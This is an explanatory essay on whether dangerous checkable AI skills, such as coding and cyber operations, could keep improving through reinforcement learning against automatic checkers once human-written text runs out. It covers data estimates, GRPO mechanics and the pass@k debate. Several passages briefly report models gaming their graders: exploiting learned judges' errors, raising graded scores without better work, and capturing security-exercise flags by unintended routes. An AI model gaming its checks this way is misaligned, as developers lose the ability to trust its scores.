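# Dangerous AI capabilities in automatically checkable domains under a data wall

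## The limited supply of human text and the argument about checkable skills

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token. What it learns is stored in its parameters, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. An important part of this further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks, a program called a checker marks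 each attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

Pretraining uses human-written text, which is finite. The "data wall" is the point at which developers can no longer enlarge training by adding fresh human-written text. RLVR instead uses tasks whose results a program can check. Writing software, proving theorems and breaking into computers can all be checked this way, and some of these skills are dangerous. The worry is that they might keep improving after the text has run out and other abilities have stalled. The most careful estimates in this argument concern the supply of text.

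### Why larger models have needed more text

Each parameter of a standard network takes part in about six arithmetic operations for every token of training text. The computing cost of a training run is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A developer with a fixed budget $C$ can buy a bigger model or more text, and has to choose. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured which split gives the best predictions and arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter, a result that the field calls the Chinchilla ratio after the model they built with it. Putting $D = 20N$ into the formula gives

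$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

Text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training. By the formula, that implies about 2.2 times as much text each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rate of 2.4 times a year by fitting a trend to some 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. A separate Epoch AI tally gives 3.7. Many developers also deliberately go well past the Chinchilla ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run for customers. Meta "overtrained" its Llama 3 70B in this way by a factor of ten.

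### How much text there is

The 2024 estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied this by the average amount of plain text per page, about 7,000 bytes, and divided by four bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each factor, they estimated a median of about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Based on experiments with filtered web text, they judged that between 10% and 40% of this is good enough to train on. They then multiplied the usable amount by up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. This gave a final estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

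That figure includes the repeats, so it is easy to misread. Taking 10% to 40% of 510 trillion gives roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct usable text.

Villalobos and colleagues compared the stock with the growth of datasets and forecast with 80% confidence that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of a hundred to 2025. The forecast projected a trend, and the same group's 2022 projection, that high-quality text would be fully used by 2024, had already failed. They attribute the change to two findings made between the two forecasts. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than books and papers, which raised their estimate of good text fivefold, and training on repeated text turned out to do little harm, which raised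 it by another two to five times.

The *synthetic pretraining tracker* shows what developers have used since, up to February 2026. It is one person's table of the figures that makers of open-weight models disclose. Later figures come from the developers themselves, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Xiaomi's page on its model MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models.

| Model | Date | Pretraining tokens | Source |
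|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | about 40 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion, partly images | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
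| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 2026 | 27 trillion | Xiaomi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| K2-Horizon (four of the six models) | 2026 | 22 trillion, about 10 trillion of it synthetic | *K2-Horizon* |

The largest datasets of early 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought them to 80 or 90 trillion by late 2026, but the largest figure in the table is 40 trillion, from April 2025. Among developers who publish the number, text per training run seems to have stopped growing somewhere between 25 and 40 trillion tokens, well below the middle estimate of the stock of human text.

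There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The developers of several of the largest closed models publish no figure. Tokens also differ in size between models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for its model and says the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it compares.

The public evidence does not settle whether pretraining as a whole had slowed by late 2026. Models were still getting bigger. DeepSeek roughly doubled both text and parameters between its third and fourth versions, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, up from one trillion for Kimi K2 a year earlier, though it left the details of training to a later report. Chips were not the limit either, since according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year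 since 2024, slower than the surge of 2023 but still fast. Most likely, the growth of training text slowed while parameters and compute continued to grow quickly. That could be an early sign of the wall, or it could equally mean that developers found better uses for their money than another ten trillion tokens of low-quality web text.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov (2025) gives a sharper version of the shortage argument in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A data centre then under construction for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, would hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which could together perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second. At 40% utilisation for three and a half months, they could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is about eight times as many as the largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, which took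 about 5 × 10²⁶.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula implies that such a run would use 5.8 trillion parameters and about 115 trillion tokens. That is about three times as many tokens as in the largest disclosed dataset, but within the estimated range for the stock of human text.

Nesov thinks 20 is the wrong ratio. Meta's report on Llama 3 found about 40 to be best at larger scale. Most leading open models are also now sparse "mixture-of-experts" networks, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. Sparse models learn more for a given amount of compute, but they need more text to do it. A comparison from January 2025 that Nesov cites found that a model which activates one parameter in 32 does best with about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary one. Forty times six is 240, and then

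$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{240}{6} \times 4 \times 10^{27}} = 4 \times 10^{14},$$

or 400 trillion tokens. With one parameter in eight active the ratio is about 120 and the requirement about 280 trillion.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run needs 400 trillion tokens only when it reaches 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the level that Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch associate with their median year of 2028. Sparse models reach the same shortage with about a twelfth of the compute, which is two years sooner at the growth rate Nesov assumes (3.55 times a year).

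The 240 is uncertain because it is the product of two measurements that different groups made on different data, both at far less compute than 4 × 10²⁷ operations. It also describes the most efficient use of a compute budget, and developers often depart from that. *DeepSeek-V4* gives its larger model 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, a ratio of about 670, in a run that by the formula took only about 10²⁵ operations. A developer who is short of text can instead train a larger model on less of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this "undertraining" could deliver gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before it levels off. So 400 trillion tokens is the amount that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations could use most efficiently. A run of that size with a quarter as many tokens would still produce a better model than its predecessors, but it would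 use its compute less efficiently.

Repeating text makes up part of the shortfall. The main evidence comes from 2023 experiments in which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for many passes over the same text and worked out how much new text each pass was worth. On Nesov's reading, up to about five passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and passes up to about the fifteenth still help somewhat. Villalobos and colleagues stop at five because later passes waste so much compute. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens make 200 trillion, half of what Nesov's sparse model could use. By 2028 or so, runs of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need 1,400 trillion tokens, which would take 14 passes over even a 100-trillion-token dataset.

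A commenter on Nesov's essay questioned whether these results hold for larger datasets. The experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and a dataset fifty times larger already contains the same ideas in many phrasings, so a second pass might add less. Nesov replied that repetition should be compared with adding the low-quality text a developer would otherwise have to use. In one of the 2023 experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it. This reply is reasonable, but it only addresses which of two bad options is better and leaves open how well repetition works on much larger datasets.

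Developers are trying to postpone the data wall, many of them by generating new text with models. *Kimi K2* (2025) starts from the "increasingly limited availability" of high-quality human text, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of 17 trillion tokens, of which the developers generated more than 8 trillion by the tracker's count. *It's All Training* (2026) presents small models trained only on synthetic text that match or trail rivals trained on 80 to 700 times more tokens, though the synthetic text was derived from Wikipedia articles written by people. DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data for fear of model collapse, the deterioration that occurs when models learn from other models' output. Other developers try to learn more from each token or each operation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims a tenfold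 saving over leading open models, but this is the company's own claim and the saving is in compute, while the wall limits data. A third approach applies reinforcement learning to ordinary prose. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) hide the next sentence of a document, let the model reason before it guesses the sentence, and have a second model judge whether the guess means the same as the original. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 3.0 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 8.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

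### The argument and its premises

The worry about checkable skills can now be put as an argument:

1. Human-written text is running out, so pretraining will stop delivering the gains it used to.
2. Training against checkers does not need more of that text.
3. Software engineering, mathematics, cyber operations and parts of AI research have checkers.
4. These are the capabilities that matter most for severe risk.
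5. A data wall would therefore leave the worst risks unconstrained.

The pieces come from different people, and neither Villalobos and colleagues nor Nesov hold all five.

There is broad agreement that the stock of human text is finite, but much less that this will slow AI progress. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at only 10%. Villalobos and colleagues, whose paper is the standard citation for the data wall, expect developers to overcome it with synthetic data, other kinds of data and better methods. They are less hopeful about finding more text. Social media and private messages hold about a quadrillion tokens each, but using them would be a grave breach of privacy, and all of it together would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Hiring people to write is worse value, since ten million typists working eight hours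 a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The claim that checkers can replace text is the weakest part of the argument. It is clearly true in the sense that an RLVR run uses no new web pages. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, and Villalobos and colleagues point to mathematics, programming and games as the areas where machine-made training data has worked best, because a program can throw out the bad examples. But the argument also requires that such training can keep raising a model's ability while the base model stays the same. Nesov doubts this. He suspects that RLVR mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, in which case progress would stall if base models stopped improving.

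There is also more direct evidence that the two stages are linked. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model of the software company Cursor, reports that the developers gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code before reinforcement learning, and that more pretraining led to better results afterwards. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a small scale. Their model scored 27.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition after RLVR alone and 29.9% when their extra stage of training on ordinary text came first. Both results suggest that RLVR would progress more slowly without fresh text, though neither shows that it would stop.

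Code and mathematics can be checked automatically, since a test suite runs in seconds and a proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof. A cyber exercise can hide a secret string on the target machine that only a successful intruder could read. AI research is only partly checkable. A machine can calculate how well a model predicts held-out text for a given amount of compute, the measure on which Magic bases its claim of a tenfold saving, but it cannot calculate which experiment is worth running. Getting more out of each token is also a measurable research goal, so models that became good at it would delay the data wall for every other ability too. Nesov objected in 2025 that he saw no public evidence that training on checkable tasks carried over far beyond competition mathematics and coding.

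The nearest thing to an agreed list of the dangerous capabilities that matter most is in the developers' safety frameworks, where each company names the capabilities it tests for and the safeguards each would trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and signs that a model could undermine human control. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for the same classes of weapon and for AI research, and monitored cyber operations without setting one.

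These documents only partly support the fourth premise. Cyber operations and AI research appear both in the documents and on the list of checkable skills, and software engineering matters because both depend on it. Mathematics is also checkable, but none of the frameworks includes it. All three include biological weapons, though no program can check within seconds whether a culture would grow or a pathogen would spread. The premise can therefore support, at most, the claim that some of the worst risks lie in checkable domains.

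The conclusion also requires text to be scarce enough to hold back general ability, and training against checkers to be productive enough to continue without it. The first condition fails if Villalobos and colleagues are right about the substitutes for human text, because pretraining would then carry on and there would be no data wall. The second fails if Nesov's suspicion about RLVR is right. In that case the wall would hold back cyber operations along with everything else, and he thinks the resulting slowdown could last for decades. Nesov expected the uncertainty about RLVR to be mostly resolved by 2028.

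## How reinforcement learning against an automatic checker works

Whether training against checkers could continue without new text depends on how much a model can learn from a program that only grades its work. In this training, the developer's computers repeat one short cycle thousands of times.

### One training step

A developer first prepares a stock of tasks. Each task comes with the software in which the model attempts it and a checker that scores the result, and the field calls the whole package an environment. For a mathematics question, the environment is little more than the question and its answer. For a programming task, it includes a copy of the code that needs changing and the tools to run it. A training step then goes as follows:

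1. The training software draws a batch of tasks.
2. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, often 8 or 16. It picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker scores every attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The software compares each score with the average of its group.
5. It changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and the tokens in below-average attempts less probable.

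The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few chips, reports that generating the attempts takes most of the time. The model writes each attempt token by token, while comparing its score with the average takes only a little arithmetic.

The aim is to find the parameters $\theta$ that make the average score as high as possible:

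$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\ o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(q,o)\,].$$

Here $q$ is a task from the stock $D$, $o$ is an attempt that the model $\pi_\theta$ makes at it, and $r$ is the checker's score. The most widely used way of pursuing this aim is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto algorithm for RLVR. It gives each attempt an "advantage", which is the attempt's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

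$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation.

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Rarer results have advantages of larger magnitude. If only 1 of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. If 15 of 16 succeed, the single failure gets −3.87, and each success gets +0.26.

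Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of the task's difficulty. A success on a hard question, where most attempts fail, counts for more than a success on an easy one. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates difficulty by training a second neural network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the score. GRPO estimates it from the scores of the other attempts.

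The advantages then determine how the parameters change. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, write the quantity that GRPO maximises as an average, to which each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The average runs over the tokens of each attempt and then over the attempts in the group. $A$ is the attempt's advantage, and the ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the changed model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. If the advantage is positive, raising the ratio increases the token's contribution only up to $1+\varepsilon$, and if the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio increases it only down to $1-\varepsilon$. This "clipping" stops one batch from changing the model too much.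 The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A successful attempt may include a wrong turn that the model later corrected, and the update makes that wrong turn more probable along with the rest of the attempt. Helpful steps occur more often in successes than in failures, so training gradually favors them over unhelpful ones, but this takes a great many attempts.

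### Origins and early results

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (November 2024), a report on a family of open models. The report describes RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods, some of which had already trained models on the results of running the code they wrote. The developers collected about 30,000 tasks, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a constraint that a program could check. A correct response earned 10 points, and any other response earned none. They trained the models with PPO, and the gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set.

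*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reported a much larger effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, though the developers had shown it no examples of this.

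Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to an earlier DeepSeek project, DeepSeekMath. The book is mainly about the older method in its title, which trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its predictions as the score. RLVR replaces this second model with a program.

Replacing learned judges with automatic checkers allowed much longer training. DeepSeek avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit the judges' errors during long runs. It did use them to train R1 to be helpful and harmless, which no program could check, but only for the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training risked the same exploitation. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, adding a learned judge's score to the checker's gave worse results than using the checker alone. Programs have exploitable errors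 too, but a run of 10,400 steps against simple rules still produced large gains.

### Why some groups teach nothing

A group is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the mean is 0 or 1 respectively, and every score equals it. All the advantages are then zero, so the group affects the parameters only through the penalty term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

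How often this happens depends on how often the model already solves the task. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G,$$

and contains both outcomes with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$. For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate on one attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both outcomes |
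|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% | 56% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 56% |

A task that the model solves once in twenty attempts therefore provides a signal in more than half of groups, while a task that it solves once in a thousand provides one in about 1 group out of 63. Larger groups help only if the model sometimes succeeds. For an even chance of at least one success, a developer would need 693 attempts on the harder task, compared with 14 on the easier one.

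Verma describes a run of this last kind. He chose a task far beyond the base model, and the score stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps before he gave up. The model improved only after he switched to an easier task and gradually raised the difficulty. A model can still learn when most steps show no reward. In a later run on competition mathematics, 70% of steps showed none, and Verma nearly cancelled the run before finding that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

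Developers have several ways to avoid wasted groups. *Rewarding the Unlikely* saved up attempts with nonzero advantages and updated the model only once they filled a batch. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) tested their environments with a model beforehand and discarded those it always or never solved. Developers can also train the model briefly on worked examples. In one of Verma's projects, the model had to use a search engine, but it wrote malformed queries and failed every time. After training on a few hundred examples of correct queries, it succeeded on some attempts, which reinforcement learning could then reinforce.

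The base model must therefore succeed occasionally before RLVR can improve it, and its first successes depend mostly on what it learned in pretraining. A few hundred worked examples can fill small gaps, such as the format of a search query, but they cannot replace the trillions of tokens from which a model learns what a search engine is or how programs work. A data wall would affect RLVR indirectly, by limiting how good the starting model can be.

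Tasks that are out of reach at first can come within reach, though, because practice on easier tasks can raise the success rate on harder ones. If that rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of useful groups rises from 1.6% to 15%, and the model can begin learning from the harder tasks directly. Researchers disagree about how far a model can improve this way, and about whether it gains new abilities or only uses old ones more reliably.

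Training can reduce the variety in a model's outputs that further improvement depends on. Huang and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning, appeared less and less often as low-probability choices under standard GRPO. Performance levelled off and then collapsed. When they protected such words from excessive penalties, they could continue training a 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps. So at least some plateaus come from the algorithm, and a better algorithm can postpone them without any new text.

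### The main kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares an answer with a key. *DeepSeek-R1* and *Tulu 3* both describe such checkers for mathematics, in which a program extracts the model's final answer and tests whether it matches the key. This takes almost no time, but it works only for questions whose answers are already known. It also ignores the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out scores as well as a sound one.

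Some tasks don't need an answer key because a program can test the answer against the rules of the problem. In Sudoku, an example from He and colleagues, filling in the grid is hard but checking a full one is easy. They had a language model write both the puzzles and the checking programs, and kept 418 environments after filtering. One checker can check any number of puzzles of the same type.

For software, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. DeepSeek used a compiler and ready-made test cases to score competition programs. Tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Models can write additional tests, and *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) suggests that with enough tests even larger systems can be checked almost automatically,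 though only to an extent.

Proof assistants such as Lean are a stricter checker for mathematical proofs. They accept a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. They do not need a known proof to compare against, so a model can practise on statements that nobody has proved. DeepSeek also used GRPO to train a theorem prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The weak point is the translation into the formal language, because if a person or a model translates the theorem incorrectly, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

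In security exercises, the checker instantly compares the model's answer with a flag, a secret string planted on the target machine. A flag of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the model has almost no chance of guessing it. A match confirms that the model obtained the flag, but not that it used the intended weakness.

A checker can also measure a quantity, such as how long a program takes to run, after confirming that the output is still correct, or the training loss of a small language model, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Such scores are more useful than pass or fail because attempts rarely tie. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds and four attempts to speed it up save 0, 1, 1 and 2 seconds. The mean saving is 1 second, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The model learns something from the group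 even if the developer wanted to save 5 seconds and nobody has ever done so. An initial success is therefore less necessary where a program can measure partial progress. Verma recommends graded scores for this reason, but warns that they also give a model more ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

Google's AlphaEvolve uses a measured score to search for better solutions to a single problem. It has a language model propose solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. Unlike RLVR, AlphaEvolve does not retrain the model, but it needs the same sort of checker.

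### Which domains suit this training

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave a general account of these cases in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. People can create some of this difference, for example by writing the answer key or the test cases in advance. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

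According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties.

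Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei observes, researchers rarely build benchmarks that are hard to check, which leaves few cases for comparison. The law also explains little about how a model gets its first success. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but the check gives no partial credit, and a model that guesses at random will almost never succeed.

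Checks need to be fast and run in parallel because training involves so many attempts. If a person spent five minutes marking each of the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's run, it would take about 440,000 hours, or about 220 years of full-time work. A unit test or a comparison with an answer key makes the same run practical.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, added another condition in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why models had improved much more slowly at using a computer, for example to order goods or file taxes through a website, than at coding and mathematics. Computer use is also easy to check, since an order either goes through or does not. He argued that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt the same task many times in parallel from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand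 copies of a model identical copies of a software project, but cannot send them all through the checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block the automated traffic.

GRPO attributes differences in score within a group of attempts to the model's actions, so the attempts must all start from the same state. If an online shop's stock or page layout changed between attempts, some of the differences would come from the shop, and the update would reward lucky choices. These effects would average out over enough attempts, but a live website also limits the number of attempts.

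Patel's explanation is plausible, but he does not isolate it from two other causes he mentions. Pretraining data contains far less good visual material than text, and video quickly uses up the amount of input a model can handle at once. If the shortage of visual data is a cause, computer use is an example of weak pretraining holding back a checkable skill. Measuring how much models improve after practising on realistic copies of websites would help test his explanation. Developers already build copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail, but Patel describes the work as laborious and hard to scale. He expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves, which would mean that better coding makes computer use easier to train.

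Some dangerous skills meet the condition more easily than online shopping does. A developer can save a practice network of virtual machines in its initial state, start a thousand copies and let a model attack all of them at once. But if the model attacks a real organisation's network, the defenders may notice the first attempt and change the system before the second.

For many other skills, Patel sees no way to build a copy to practice on. Starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election takes months or years of dealing with other people, and nobody can go back to the first day and change one decision. AI developers are betting that practice on millions of repeatable tasks will produce a general competence that carries over to such skills. Patel regards whether it will as an open empirical question.

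## Whether this training adds abilities or draws out existing ones

The data wall argument depends on what RLVR does with tasks that the base model solves rarely or never. If Nesov's suspicion is right, RLVR only makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has. A model that found a certain proof once in a hundred attempts might find it nine times in ten after training. Users would see rapid progress until the model used all of these abilities reliably, after which only a better base model would help. If RLVR instead adds new abilities, each round of training can start from a stronger model than the last, and checkable skills could keep growing on a fixed stock of text.

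### Pass@k

Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same tasks and comparing their pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single task, pass@k is the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate on one attempt. A benchmark score is the average over all its tasks, and pass@1 is the ordinary average score. At large $k$, a task counts as solved even if the model succeeds very rarely.

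A hypothetical base model has a 1% success rate on every task. After training, its success rate is 90% on 60% of the tasks and zero on the rest.

| Attempts per task | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 91 | 60% | 60% |
| 400 | 98% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer on the first try, but it can no longer solve 40% of the tasks, and the base model overtakes it near 91 attempts. The curves should cross like this if training concentrated the model on some of its existing solutions at the expense of others, whereas the trained model should stay ahead however large the number of attempts $k$ becomes if training mostly added abilities.

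In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

One success in 256 attempts gives an estimated pass@128 of 50%, so a single lucky attempt can change the score a lot when $k$ is high.

### The Tsinghua experiments

The dispute began in April 2025 with a study from Tsinghua University. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models that other groups had trained with RLVR to the same models before that training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to the 2024 AIME. They also tested programming with 7- and 14-billion-parameter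 models and visual reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated from the mathematics curves that the crossing points fell between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

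The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had missed. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one set of tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning.

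Their own controlled experiment gives a less dramatic picture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the drop at 256 attempts was less than one point, and three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly beat the base model. On the easier MATH500 set, all six slightly beat the base model. The narrowing became clear only with longer training, while pass@1 was still rising slowly.

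The best pass@1 in the table is 41 points below 69.1%, so even if that figure were a hard ceiling, elicitation would have much room to improve results. A developer whose base models stopped improving could work on that gap for a long time. Nesov worries about harder tasks, where base models do not succeed reliably even in 400 attempts. He noted that the crossing point barely moved between algorithms and came at lower $k$ with more training, and he inferred that a base model's score at the crossing might cap what even a much longer training run could reach.

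### Gains from one example and from random marks

The case for elicitation became stronger when researchers removed most of the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model in separate runs, each on a single problem. One problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Almost all the others they tried raised accuracy by about 30 points or more. One of these was a simple problem about the wind pressure on a sail, with a slightly wrong answer key that gave 12.8 instead of about 12.7.

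Training on a problem about a sail also improved the model's geometry and number theory, which that problem cannot teach, so most of the skill must already have been in the base model. Some of the gain came from the model learning to put its answer where the marking program checked for it, not from better mathematics. When Wang and colleagues trained with no marks, using only a term that encouraged more varied output, the model's score still rose by 27.4 points.

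According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with marks assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the marks were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain was much smaller on the 2025 AIME.

Researchers disagree about the cause. The group behind the experiment blamed clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which seemed to strengthen the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning the test problems were in the pretraining text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation*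 (2025) replies that none of its training problems came from the sources Qwen's developers list, but the test problems could still have leaked.

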